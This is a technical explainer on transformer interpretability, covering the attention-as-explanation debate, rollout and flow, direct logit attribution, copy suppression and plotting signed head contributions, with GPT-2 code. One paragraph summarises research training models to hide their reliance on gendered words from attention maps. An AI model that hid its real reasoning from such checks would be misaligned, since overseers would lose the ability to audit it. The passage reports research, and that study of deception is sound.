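By 2019, many papers presented attention maps as showing what a model had based its answer on. Jain and Wallace challenged this in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). Their main models were recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time, rather than transformers. A single attention layer on top averaged the word vectors into one vector for the classifier. The tasks included judging the sentiment of reviews, answering questions and detecting diagnoses in hospital notes.

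Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with two other measures of importance, the gradient for each word and the effect of deleting it, and found generally weak agreement. They then shuffled the weights at random, which often barely changed the prediction. Finally, they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that gave nearly the same prediction, and found them for many texts. They argued that if very different sets of weights give the same prediction, none of them can be the reason for it. The diabetes notes were one exception, because a few words were strong evidence and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

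In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith reached the milder conclusion that attention is a noisy guide to importance. They studied text classifiers, again mostly recurrent, and set attention weights to zero to see when the predicted category changed. Removing the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but it seldom changed the category. They then removed words one after another until the category changed. This often took more removals when they ranked the words by attention than when they ranked them by gradients.

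Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), using the same kind of recurrent classifier. When they replaced the learned weights with equal ones, accuracy hardly fell on some datasets. The model had little need for attention there, so shuffling the weights could not reveal much. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without a model that would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter could train whole models to give similar predictions from different weights, but this was harder.

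The last test put the attention weights into a simpler network that processed each word on its own. This network performed better with the original weights than with those from the adversarially trained models, so the original weights contained information about which words mattered for the task.

Jain and Wallace showed that a prediction does not determine a unique set of attention weights, and Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the learned weights can still be meaningful. These findings are compatible, since the two sides were partly answering different questions. Whether attention weights explain a prediction also depends on what one wants from an explanation, because it is easier to give a plausible reason for an answer than an accurate account of how the model computed it.

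Later work on transformers gave firmer answers to the narrower question of whether attention weights measure contributions. Kobayashi and colleagues' results show that they do not, since large weights in BERT are often applied to short vectors. Brunner and colleagues showed in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2020) that different weights can produce the same head output. A head in BERT-base has value vectors of 64 entries, so on a text of 128 tokens there are at least 63 independent ways to shift a row's weights, while keeping their sum at 1, without changing the head's output.

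Attention maps can also be misleading. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2020), Pruthi and colleagues trained models, including BERT, to assign very little attention to words such as gendered pronouns while still relying on them for predictions. Low attention to a sensitive word therefore does not prove that a model makes its predictions without using it. These models were deliberately trained this way, so the result does not show that ordinary models do the same.

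Attention maps are still useful because they accurately show which tokens a head attends to, but the weights don't measure how much each token contributed to the answer.

### Following attention through several layers

By the later layers of a deep model, the residual stream at "John" also contains information that earlier heads copied from other tokens. An attention map from a late layer therefore shows which positions a head attends to, but not which words the information came from.

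Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to trace it back in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). The first, attention rollout, averages the heads in each layer and then averages the result with the identity matrix, to represent the residual stream carrying each token's own vector forward:

$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{A}^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)} \hat{A}^{(1)}.$$

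Take a model with two layers of one head each. In the first layer, "John" gives weights of 0.8 to the start token and 0.2 to itself, and "Smith" has the usual 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. In the second layer, "Smith" gives 0.2 to the start token, 0.6 to "John" and 0.2 to itself. After averaging with the identity, the rows are:

| Layer and destination | start | John | Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
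| Layer 1, John | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Layer 1, Smith | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Layer 2, Smith | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Information from the start token can reach "Smith" directly in layer 2, or through either of the other positions. Rollout multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the paths:

$$0.10 \times 1 + 0.30 \times 0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.35 = 0.43.$$

The same calculation gives 0.24 for "John" and 0.33 for "Smith". "John" had the largest weight in the second layer's map, 0.6, but has the smallest share after rollout.

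The second method, attention flow, treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes and finds the most that could flow from each input token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. The three paths from the start token carry 0.10, 0.30 and 0.35, for a total of 0.75. The totals for "John" and "Smith" are 0.40 and 0.55. These values need not sum to 1 because the method calculates each token's maximum separately. Attention flow is much slower than the first method on long texts.

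Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on small transformers, including one that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural. In the upper layers, both methods matched the effect of blanking out each word more closely than the raw weights did. That is a reasonable argument for using them instead of an attention map from a single late layer, but both rest on strong assumptions.

One of these is the equal split between attention and the residual stream. Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) found in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* that attention mixes tokens less than earlier studies had assumed when the analysis includes the residual connection and normalisation. If attention made up only a fifth of each layer in the example, the rollout would be 0.18 for the start token, 0.13 for "John" and 0.69 for "Smith". Changing this split,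 which the user chooses and the model does not compute, doubles the last token's share.

Rollout also gives every head equal importance, leaves out the feed-forward blocks and ignores the value vectors. Because it ignores the value vectors, it still overstates how much sinks contribute. The first layer's head gives the start token a weight of 0.7, and rollout passes on all of that weight even though the token's vector has a length of only 1.

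### Length has no sign

Output-weighted patterns correct for short vectors, but a vector's length is never negative and doesn't show how the vector affects the logits. In the example, "John" adds the longest vector, with a length of 1.4, which could raise the logit of a particular next token, lower it or leave it unchanged. Reversing the vector would reverse its effect on every logit without changing its length.

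The three vectors can also cancel one another. Depending on their directions, the head's total output at "Smith" could have any length from 0 to 2.9, so a row with three sizeable values may come from a head whose output is zero.

Wang and colleagues' name movers and negative name movers push the logit of "Mary" in opposite directions, but an output-weighted pattern could also make "Mary" stand out equally in both. Telling them apart requires projecting each vector onto the unembedding direction of a chosen token.

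## Computing a head's signed contribution to the next token

Projecting a head's output onto a token's unembedding direction shows whether the head raises or lowers that token's logit, and by how much. Direct logit attribution does this for every component of a model. It works because the model adds its components' outputs before it computes the logits. A single head's output is also a sum, with one term for each source token, so the same method gives each source token a positive or negative number.

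### Splitting a logit into parts

At the position where the model predicts the next token, the final residual stream is the sum of everything its components wrote there:

$$x^{\text{final}} = e + \sum_{l,h} h^{(l,h)} + \sum_l m^{(l)} + \sum_l b^{(l)}.$$

Here $e$ is the embedding of the current token (plus an embedding of its position in models such as GPT-2), $h^{(l,h)}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, $m^{(l)}$ is the output of that layer's feed-forward block, and $b^{(l)}$ is the constant that its attention block adds. Leaving normalisation aside for the moment, the logit of token $y$ is the dot product of this sum with $u_y$, which is the sum of the separate dot products:

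$$\text{logit}(y) = u_y \cdot e + \sum_{l,h} u_y \cdot h^{(l,h)} + \sum_l u_y \cdot m^{(l)} + \sum_l u_y \cdot b^{(l)}.$$

In GPT-2 Small, this gives one term for the embedding, 144 for the heads, 12 for the feed-forward blocks and 12 for the attention biases. The embedding term contains no information from other positions, so it can only reflect which tokens tend to follow the current one. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama" after "Barack". Each feed-forward block's term can be split further into one term per neuron, plus a bias.

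A chart of the heads alone therefore does not add up to the logit. The heads could total −2 for a token whose logit is 15, with the feed-forward blocks supplying most of the rest. Checking the whole sum before splitting it would usually reveal a mistake in the direction, position or scaling. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a worked example on GPT-2 Small, does this by projecting the complete final residual stream, and gets 3.552, the same value as the model's own output.

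The method measures only each component's direct effect on the logits. A head also changes the input to later layers, and the formula attributes any resulting change in the logit to those later components, so a head with a contribution near zero may still be essential to the prediction.

### Handling the final normalisation

Before the unembedding, GPT-2 applies LayerNorm to the final residual stream:

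$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the vector's entries, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by $\gamma$ are linear steps, so they apply to each component separately. The difficulty is $\sigma$, which depends on all the components at once.

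The usual solution is to run the model, record $\sigma$ at the position of interest, and treat it as a constant. The normalisation then becomes part of the direction:

$$r_y = \frac{\gamma \odot u_y}{\sigma}.$$

This is the readout direction for token $y$. A component's contribution is the dot product of $r_y$ with the component's output, after subtracting the mean of the output's entries if the model uses LayerNorm. The vector $\beta$ adds a constant to each logit, whatever the text. In GPT-2 Small, according to TransformerLens, these constants put "John" about 1 logit ahead of "Mary".

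All contributions at a given position are divided by the same $\sigma$, so the division doesn't change their signs or order. But $\sigma$ differs between positions and prompts, so comparisons across them must include it. Omitting $\gamma$ is riskier even at one position, because $\gamma$ scales the entries by different amounts and leaving it out can reverse a contribution's sign.

Treating $\sigma$ as a constant also introduces an error, because each component affects it. In a simplified example, normalisation divides a vector by its length, and the final residual stream is (6, 8), which has length 10. If the unembedding direction is (1, 0), the logit is 6/10 = 0.6. If one head wrote (0, 8), direct logit attribution gives it 0, because its output is at right angles to the unembedding direction. Without the head, the residual stream would be (6, 0), with length 6, and the logit would be 1.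 The head therefore lowered the logit by 0.4, entirely by making the residual stream longer.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error in GPT-2 Small. They compared direct logit attribution with the exact direct effect, which subtracts a head's output $c$ from the final residual stream and normalises again:

$$\text{direct effect}(c) = u_y \cdot \text{LN}(x^{\text{final}}) - u_y \cdot \text{LN}(x^{\text{final}} - c).$$

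For the correct next token in 1,000 texts of 512 tokens, the average error was 49% of the average size of the exact effect. Baroni and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of the model that replaces each LayerNorm with a fixed linear step, and the error was zero in that version.

An error of that size makes small contributions hard to trust, although the average does not show how often the sign was wrong. Calculating the exact effect for a few heads takes little compute, since it needs only the saved residual stream and no second run of the model. However, the exact effects of all the components no longer add up to the logit. A sensible compromise is to use the fixed scale for the full breakdown and then recompute the largest terms exactly.

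Some studies leave out the normalisation. Wang and colleagues did so for one comparison in GPT-2, after finding that more complex approximations gave similar correlations. Gema and colleagues also left it out when ranking heads, because in the RMSNorm models they tested it acts almost like a single rescaling per generated token.

### Splitting a head by source token

A head's output is a weighted sum over source tokens, $h_i = \sum_j A_{ij} W_O v_j$. Its contribution to a logit therefore splits in the same way:

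$$r_y \cdot h_i = \sum_j c_{ij}(y), \qquad c_{ij}(y) = A_{ij}\,\bigl(r_y \cdot W_O v_j\bigr).$$

The number in brackets is the projection of the source token's vector onto the readout direction. It equals the amount the head would add to the logit if it gave all its attention to that token. The attention weight scales this amount down. Attention weights are never negative, so the projection alone determines the sign of a contribution.

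In the "John Smith" example, the vectors for the three tokens have lengths of 1, 7 and 8. Take "John" as the output token, so the question is whether the head makes the model more likely to write "John" next. Suppose that the readout direction has length one and the projections onto it are 0.1, −6 and 4:

| Source token | Attention weight | Projection | Contribution to "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
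| John | 0.2 | −6 | −1.20 |
| Smith | 0.1 | 4 | 0.40 |
| Total | 1.0 | | −0.73 |

The start token receives 70% of the attention but hardly affects the logit. "John" has the largest effect, and it is negative, so attending to "John" makes a second "John" less likely. "Smith" raises the logit but offsets only a third of this effect, so the head lowers the logit overall. The output-weighted pattern for the same head was 0.7, 1.4 and 0.8, which was correctly largest for "John" but could not show that "John" and "Smith" have opposite effects.

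The following code calculates these numbers for one layer of GPT-2 Small. Its target is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", for reasons explained below:

```python
import torch
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer

torch.set_grad_enabled(False)
model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2-small")
text = "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
_, cache = model.run_with_cache(text, remove_batch_dim=True)

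mary = model.to_single_token(" Mary")
john = model.to_single_token(" John")
direction = model.W_U[:, mary] - model.W_U[:, john]
direction = direction / cache["ln_final.hook_scale"][-1]

def contributions(layer):
    weights = cache["pattern", layer][:, -1]        # head × source
    values = cache["v", layer]                      # source × head × entry
    readout = model.W_O[layer] @ direction          # head × entry
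    return weights * torch.einsum("shd,hd->hs", values, readout)

print(contributions(9)[9])    # L9H9: one signed number per source token
```

By default, TransformerLens folds $\gamma$ into the unembedding matrix and removes the mean from everything the components write, so the code only has to divide by $\sigma$. The line that computes `readout` multiplies the direction by the output matrix once per head. Each projection is then a dot product of two 64-entry vectors, so the code doesn't have to build a 768-entry vector for every source token.

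Other architectures need small changes. If a model gates a head's output, the gate has to multiply the values before the projection, as in the output-weighted pattern. The learned bias in gpt-oss adds no term.

### Why logits and not probabilities

Probabilities are easier to interpret than logits, but heads' separate contributions to a probability do not generally sum to their combined effect. Suppose only two tokens are possible and their logits start out equal, so each has a probability of 0.5. Two heads each add 2 to the first token's logit. Either head alone would raise the token's probability to 0.88, a gain of 0.38. Together they raise it to 0.98, a gain of 0.48, which is less than the 0.76 obtained by summing their separate gains. If the heads were added one at a time, the first would contribute 0.38 and the second 0.10, although both did the same thing. In logits, each contributes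 2 and the total is 4.

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TPA*, measure contributions to probabilities in order to detect answers that contradict a retrieved document. They apply the unembedding and softmax to the residual stream before and after each attention or feed-forward block, and count the change in probability as the block's contribution. The final normalisation has its own term. The contributions add up exactly to the final probability, but they depend on the order of the blocks.

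The probability changes from separate heads in an attention block do not sum to the block's change. Lu and colleagues therefore calculate each head's logit contribution and divide the block's change among the heads in proportion to the exponentials of those contributions. They then divide each head's share among the source tokens in proportion to its attention weights.

The totals are correct, but the method loses much of the detail. An exponential is always positive, so every head receives the same sign as its block, even if its actual contribution has the opposite sign. Splitting a head's share among source tokens in proportion to attention weight also brings back the problem that the projections solved. In the running example, the start token would receive 70% of the head's share and "John" only 20%. The numbers may still be useful inputs for a detector, but they do not show which source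 tokens supported the output.

### Comparing two output tokens

Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the softmax cancels a common shift. A head can therefore make a large positive contribution to a token's logit without making that token more likely, if it raises the other logits equally.

One solution is to subtract the average unembedding vector over the whole vocabulary, as *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) does. The contribution then measures how much a component favours the token over the average token. But most of the vocabulary has almost no chance of coming next, so favouring the token over that average may have little effect on its probability. For small changes in the logits, the change in a token's log-probability is the change in its logit minus the probability-weighted average change across all logits.

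When there are two natural candidates, it is simpler to use the difference between their logits. Any common shift cancels, and the difference has a direct meaning:

$$\text{logit}(a) - \text{logit}(b) = \log \frac{p(a)}{p(b)}.$$

A logit difference of 3.5 means the first token is about 33 times as likely as the second. The calculation stays the same, except that the readout direction is $r_a - r_b$.

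The choice of the second token matters a great deal. Suppose the running example's head also contributes to the logits of "Mary" and "Smith":

| Target | From start | From John | From Smith | Head total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "John" | 0.07 | −1.20 | 0.40 | −0.73 |
| "Mary" | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| "Smith" | 0.07 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −1.13 |
| "John" minus "Mary" | 0 | −1.40 | 0.20 | −1.20 |
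| "John" minus "Smith" | 0 | −0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The head opposes "John" when the alternative is "Mary" but supports it when the alternative is "Smith", because it lowers the logit of "Smith" even more than that of "John". Whether the head supports "John" therefore depends on the alternative. The start token's small contribution cancels out in both differences because it raises all three logits equally.

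That cancellation can also hide an important contribution. A head that raises the logits of both names by 3 scores zero on their difference, although it may be the reason the model writes a name and not "the". Comparing one of the names with "the" as well would reveal this role.

### Name movers and negative name movers

The sentence in the code comes from Wang and colleagues' 2022 study of a task called indirect object identification. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model's logit for the correct name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the repeated name, and it was higher in 99.3% of cases. Wang and colleagues attributed most of this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads.

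The TransformerLens demo applies direct logit attribution to eight prompts of this kind. The prompts form four pairs, and each name in a pair is the right answer once. Any constant advantage for one name, such as the one $\beta$ gives "John", therefore cancels in the average.

Nearly all of the difference comes from attention and little from the feed-forward blocks. Layer 9 contributes most, while layers 10 and 11 make the answer worse. Within those layers, a few heads account for most of the effect. The name movers L9H6 and L9H9 have large positive contributions, and the negative name movers L10H7 and L11H10 have large negative ones. L10H7 alone contributes about −1.9, which makes the wrong name about seven times as likely relative to the right one.

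Both groups attend to "Mary", and the name movers' average attention weight on the correct name was 0.59. Wang and colleagues plotted the attention to each name against the head's projection onto that name's unembedding direction and found a correlation above 0.81. So if a head's sign is already known, its attention weight is a fairly good guide to the size of its contribution on this task.

They then tested whether the heads copy names in general. They took the residual stream at a name after the first feed-forward block, passed it through a head's OV circuit as if the head attended only to that name, and checked whether the name was among the five highest logits. The name was in the top five in over 95% of cases for each name mover, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the negative name movers, they reversed the sign of the OV circuit first, and the name was in the top five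 in 98% of cases, compared with 12% for an average head.

Direct logit attribution finds only the end of this circuit. Earlier heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. A group called S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") then passes this information to the last position, where it changes the name movers' queries so that they attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". Direct logit attribution assigns the effect of this shift to the name movers, even though the S-inhibition heads caused it.

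Chen and colleagues extend the method to cover such cases. They start from each component's direct contribution and pass it backwards, dividing it among the earlier components that supplied the head's queries, keys and values. On all 100 prompts, the S-inhibition heads appeared among the heads that fed the name movers' queries, with a median rank of first. But components in the first layer also received high scores, even when the prompts no longer contained a repeated name. A component that does much the same on every text can therefore score highly, so it helps to compare the scores with those on a similar prompt that doesn't involve the task.

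### Copy suppression

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head L10H7 on ordinary web text and found a reason why a trained model would contain heads that lower the correct next token's score.

Copy suppression has three steps. First, earlier components predict that a word from the text will appear again, as when "All's fair in love and" leads them to predict "love". L10H7 then attends from "and" back to "love". Finally, it lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely. Similarly, in "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess passwords", the head helps to prevent the model from repeating "Adobe" in place of "passwords".

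The same behaviour is harmful in the "Mary and John" sentences. The name movers predict "Mary", which is the right answer, but L10H7 suppresses it because it has already appeared.

McDougall and colleagues used the head's weights to check the last two steps. For 85% of the vocabulary, attending to a token makes its logit one of the ten that fall most. For 96% of the vocabulary, when the model is predicting a token, the head's query matches that same token best. The second result comes from an idealised setting in which each position holds information about only one token, so it overstates how cleanly the head works in practice. The suppression also appeared in real text, where a source token that L10H7 attended to strongly was among the ten most suppressed tokens in 78% of cases.

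To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they split its output by source token and projected each vector onto the unembedding direction of its source token. They kept only the negative components, and only for the 5% of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced everything else with average values. This reduced version preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions, on a scale where replacing the head's whole direct effect with its average counts as 0%.

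The split projects the vector from each source token onto that same token, so the vector from "love" is projected onto "love" and the vector from "fair" onto "fair". This suits a head that suppresses whatever it attends to. In the running example, "John" contributes −1.20 to the output "John", which is what a copy-suppressing head would produce.

Most of L10H7's effect on the model's loss comes from its direct contribution to the logits. Direct logit attribution therefore suits this head, which is in the second-to-last layer. The method would miss more of the effect of a head that works mainly through later layers.

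### Heads that rule out digits in Sudoku

Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to Sudoku puzzles. Its vocabulary has a token for each of the 729 combinations of cell and digit. The model solved 97.5% of unseen puzzles from their starting clues.

At the token that marks the end of the clues, many heads in the middle layers attend mainly to clues from one part of the board, such as a single box or three neighbouring columns. This suggests that these heads check the rules for that region, but the attention pattern alone does not show what they do with the clues.

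Direct logit attribution shows whether a head raises or lowers each logit, which attention weights alone don't show. In a Sudoku model, a head that covers a column lowers the logits for placing a 7 anywhere in that column if it already contains one, and raises them if it doesn't. Heads that cover rows and boxes do the same. One head can therefore raise the logits for some placements and lower them for others at the same position, with the same attention weights, so its contribution has no single sign.

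Kniazev and Fijalkow then replaced the outputs of three heads with their averages and measured what happened to the logits of illegal placements, counting layers and heads from one:

| Head | Region | Change in its own region | Change in a similar region |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4H6 | Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| L5H8 | Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| L6H3 | Box 5 | +0.94 | −0.11 |

Without the head, illegal moves in its region became more likely, as expected from its signed contributions. These changes include effects through later layers, so they should have the same sign as the contributions but may differ in size.

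The last feed-forward block of this model also shows how a logit difference can hide a contribution. It contains 91 neurons that each respond when a particular cell has only one possible digit left. Each neuron adds about 3 to the logits of all nine digits for its cell, nearly equally, so the difference between two digits in that cell would show almost no contribution. Yet on boards with two such cells, removing the neurons for the cell that the model was about to fill lowered the probability of the correct placement by 0.59. These neurons influence which cell the model fills next, so the useful comparison is between placements in different cells.

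### Adding up contributions over spans of text

For a long prompt, a separate number for every head and every token is more than anyone can read. Contributions to the same logit can be added, so one can sum them over all the heads and over a whole passage:

$$C_{\text{span}}(y) = \sum_{l,h} \sum_{j \in \text{span}} c^{(l,h)}_{ij}(y).$$

*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) uses such sums to study conflicting instructions. The developer's system prompt is supposed to take priority over what the user writes. In one example, the system prompt requires at least 10 sentences and the user asks for fewer than 5. Zeng ran 120,000 prompts with conflicts through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and calculated how much each instruction contributed to the first token of the answer. Some prompts instead contained conflicting majority and minority opinions, both in the user's message.

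Zeng divided each sum by the total for the two instructions, giving shares $C_A/(C_A+C_B)$ and $C_B/(C_A+C_B)$:

| | System (A) against user (B) | Majority (A) against minority (B) |
|---|---|---|
| A's share at least as large as B's | 6.5% | 71.0% |
| Shares have opposite signs | 25.6% | 16.4% |
| A's share is the positive one, among those cases | 10.9% | 71.7% |

Zeng takes opposite signs to mean that the model has detected a conflict, and concludes that it detects conflicts with the system prompt more often but seldom resolves them in the system prompt's favour. This fits the model's behaviour in these tests, where it often ignored the system prompt.

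Shares are a poor way to present signed numbers. If the system prompt contributes −3 and the user's instruction +1, the total is −2 and the shares are 1.5 and −0.5, so the system prompt seems to support the token although it opposes it. If the contributions are 2.0 and −1.9, they nearly cancel, but the shares are 20 and −19, which makes them look enormous. The second row of the table is unaffected, because dividing two numbers by the same total cannot change whether their signs differ. The other two rows depend on how often the total was negative. Reporting the two sums instead of the shares avoids the problem.

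The choice of target token also matters. If one instruction is to answer in French and the other is to answer in English, the first token usually shows which one the model is following. If the instructions set conflicting length limits, both answers might well begin with "The", and a head's contribution to that token shows little about the conflict. Where possible, it is better to compute the difference between the head's contributions to two tokens, one that begins each kind of answer.

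Like late-layer attention maps, span sums also show the position a head reads from but not where the information originated. The user's message comes after the system prompt, so heads in earlier layers may have copied parts of the system prompt into it. The span sum would then count those parts as coming from the user's message.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses span sums in a method called V-Steer. For each head, V-Steer compares the system prompt's contribution to the next token with that of the conflicting user instruction. It selects the heads where the user's instruction contributes more by some margin. In those heads, it lengthens the value vectors at the system prompt's positions and shortens them at the user instruction's positions.

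Changing a value vector has a simpler effect than changing an attention weight. In the running example, halving the value vector of "John" changes its contribution from −1.20 to −0.60 and leaves the other two at 0.07 and 0.40. Halving its attention weight and rescaling the row to sum to 1 changes all three contributions, to −0.67 for "John" and 0.08 and 0.44 for the others. Editing values also works with fused attention kernels, since it does not require the attention matrix during generation.

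In a test with simple conflicting instructions, V-Steer raised the share of answers in which Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt from 6.8% to 83.5%. On another version of the test, the share for the 70B model rose from 4.9% to 92.0%. Zeng and colleagues ignore the final normalisation when calculating the sums. Leaving out $\sigma$ does not change which of two spans contributes more at the same position, but leaving out $\gamma$ could.

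## Displaying signed contributions

At "Smith", the invented head contributes 0.07, −1.20 and 0.40 to the logit of "John". These numbers fit a table with the same rows and columns as the attention pattern, but attention viewers are designed for numbers between 0 and 1. A white cell in an attention map means the head does not attend to the token, and a darker cell always means more attention. Contributions can be positive or negative, and they have no fixed maximum because the vector a head copies can have any length.

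The row totals of an ordinary attention pattern carry no information because they are always 1, but a row of contributions sums to the head's total direct effect on the logit, here −0.73. Rescaling the row of contributions to sum to 1 discards that number.

A layer, head, destination and source identify an attention weight, but a contribution also depends on the chosen output token. With the gpt-oss vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, the three weights at "Smith" would become 603,264 contributions. A map can show contributions to only one output token at a time, or the difference between two, and its title should name the token or tokens. The same head lowers the logit of "John" by 0.73 and raises that of "Mary" by 0.47, so a reader couldn't tell which effect an unlabelled map shows.

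Another problem with line drawings is that colour already identifies the head in Jones's design, which Vig extended. This leaves only a line's thickness or opacity to show the value, and neither can be negative.

### What common conversions do to the numbers

The usual ways of fitting numbers into the range from 0 to 1 all distort the example:

| Conversion | start | John | Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
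| None | 0.07 | −1.20 | 0.40 |
| Clip at zero | 0.07 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Absolute value | 0.07 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| Divide by the total | −0.10 | 1.64 | −0.55 |
| Stretch from smallest to largest | 0.79 | 0 | 1 |
| Softmax | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.52 |

Clipping removes the largest contribution because it is negative. The other two add up to 0.47, so the head appears to support "John" when it opposes it. Absolute values preserve the sizes but hide that the contributions from "John" and "Smith" have opposite signs. A value above 1 still exceeds a fixed scale that ends at 1.

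Dividing by the total makes the row sum to 1 again, but here the total is negative, so every sign reverses. Zeng's shares also reverse sign when the total is negative.

Stretching the values, Matplotlib's default, leaves "John" white, as if it had no effect, and makes the start token nearly as dark as "Smith". The softmax also gives "John" the smallest value, and its output looks like an ordinary attention row, so readers would not see the problem from the plot.

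Dividing by the sum of the absolute values is safer. It keeps the signs and gives 0.04, −0.72 and 0.24. This shows how one head splits its influence among tokens, but a head whose contributions were all a hundred times smaller would produce the same picture.

### Negative input in attention viewers

A viewer can clip values even if its code contains no instruction to clip them. *babi_attention.js*, a small browser viewer that draws attention as lines, sets each line's opacity to the attention weight divided by the number of heads on display, without checking the sign. With one head selected, the line to "Smith" would have an opacity of 0.40 and the line to "John" an opacity of −1.20. Browsers treat opacities below 0 as 0, so the line for the largest contribution would be invisible. They also treat opacities above 1 as 1, so contributions of 1.5 and 5 would look the same.

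Similar-looking viewers can handle the same array differently. In *bertviz gradio*, a modified copy of BertViz's head view, Python passes the attention data to a browser script, `head_view.js`, which draws the lines. The treatment of a negative number can therefore depend on that script as well as on the Python function.

The documentation for the heatmap viewers does not state that they support signed attention maps. Anthropic's README for PySvelte describes AttentionMulti as a component for attention patterns and does not mention negative values. In TransformerLensOrg's README for CircuitsVis, the only example with a negative value uses a function that colours text.

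A direct test takes less time than reading the code, and it also covers the version that the user has installed:

```python
import torch
import circuitsvis as cv
from bertviz import head_view

labels = ["start", "John", "Smith"]
signed = torch.zeros(3, 3)
signed[2] = torch.tensor([0.07, -1.20, 0.40])

# Run each call in its own notebook cell.
cv.attention.attention_patterns(tokens=labels, attention=signed[None])
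cv.attention.attention_heads(tokens=labels, attention=signed[None])
head_view([signed[None, None]], labels)
```

In each view, the cell or line from "Smith" to "John" should be the strongest, and it should have a different colour from the one from "Smith" to itself. If it is missing, the view clips negative values. If it is strong but has the same colour as the positive ones, the view does not show the sign. Changing −1.20 to −5 also shows whether the view adjusts its limits. Two functions in the same library can behave differently, so each needs its own test.

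### A grid of layers and heads

A good starting point for signed contributions is a grid with a row for each layer and a column for each head. Each cell contains the head's total contribution to one logit, or to one logit difference, at one position. Summing over source tokens makes the whole of GPT-2 Small fit into 144 cells. With the `contributions` function from the "Mary and John" example, the code is:

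```python
import matplotlib.pyplot as plt

grid = torch.stack([contributions(layer).sum(dim=-1) for layer in range(12)])
limit = grid.abs().max().item()

plt.imshow(grid.cpu(), cmap="RdBu", vmin=-limit, vmax=limit)
plt.xlabel("Head")
plt.ylabel("Layer")
plt.colorbar(label="Logit of Mary minus logit of John")
```

The palette runs from red through white to blue, with blue for heads that favour "Mary" and red for heads that favour "John". The name movers L9H6 and L9H9 should be blue and the negative name movers L10H7 and L11H10 red, although all four attend to "Mary". A separate column for the feed-forward blocks, with the same colour limits, helps to show how much of the result does not come from the heads.

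White has to represent zero, so the colour scale's limits need to be equal in size and opposite in sign. For the "John Smith" head, they would be −1.20 and 1.20. On a scale from −1.20 to 0.40, white would fall at −0.40, and a contribution of −0.20 would appear blue, as though it raised the logit.

Plots that readers will compare need the same colour limits. The head's contributions to "Mary" are 0.07, 0.20 and 0.20. If the plot for "Mary" had its own scale, both 0.20 values would be the darkest blue, as strong a colour as the −1.20 in the plot for "John". With shared limits of ±1.20, they would be at 17% of full colour strength.

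One very large value can make everything else look white. Lowering the colour scale's limits fixes this, but then every value beyond them looks the same, so the largest cells should have their numbers printed on them. The square-root scale for attention weights also works here if the code takes the square root of the absolute value and then restores the sign. This changes the colour strengths for 0.07, −1.20 and 0.40 from 6%, 100% and 33% to 24%, 100% and 58%.

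The neutral colour should blend into the background. The model and neuron views in BertViz are dark by default, so white cells would draw attention to the zeros. Cells that the causal mask excludes need a different colour, such as grey, to distinguish tokens the head could not read from tokens that had no effect.

### Sign options in Captum

Captum, Meta's library for attributing a model's output to its inputs, includes a plotting function that accepts any two-dimensional array of scores. Its `sign` argument has four settings. Applied to the three contributions with the other settings at their defaults, they give these colour strengths:

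| Setting | Colours | start | John | Smith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `"positive"` | White to green | 0.18 | 0 | 1 |
| `"negative"` | White to red | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| `"absolute_value"` (default) | White to blue | 0.06 | 1 | 0.33 |
| `"all"` | Red, white, green | 0.06 | −1 | 0.33 |

Only `"all"` keeps both the signs and the relative sizes. The default loses the sign, so a user who doesn't set this argument gets a map of magnitudes. Captum scales the positive and negative maps separately, so placing them side by side is a poor substitute. The green for "Smith" (0.40) would be as strong as the red for "John" (−1.20).

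Two of Captum's display modes for images return an error with the `"all"` setting, which is more helpful than a plot with the negative values missing. One mode multiplies the image by the scores, and the other uses the scores as the image's opacity. According to the documentation, neither can represent signed information, a limitation they share with line opacity.

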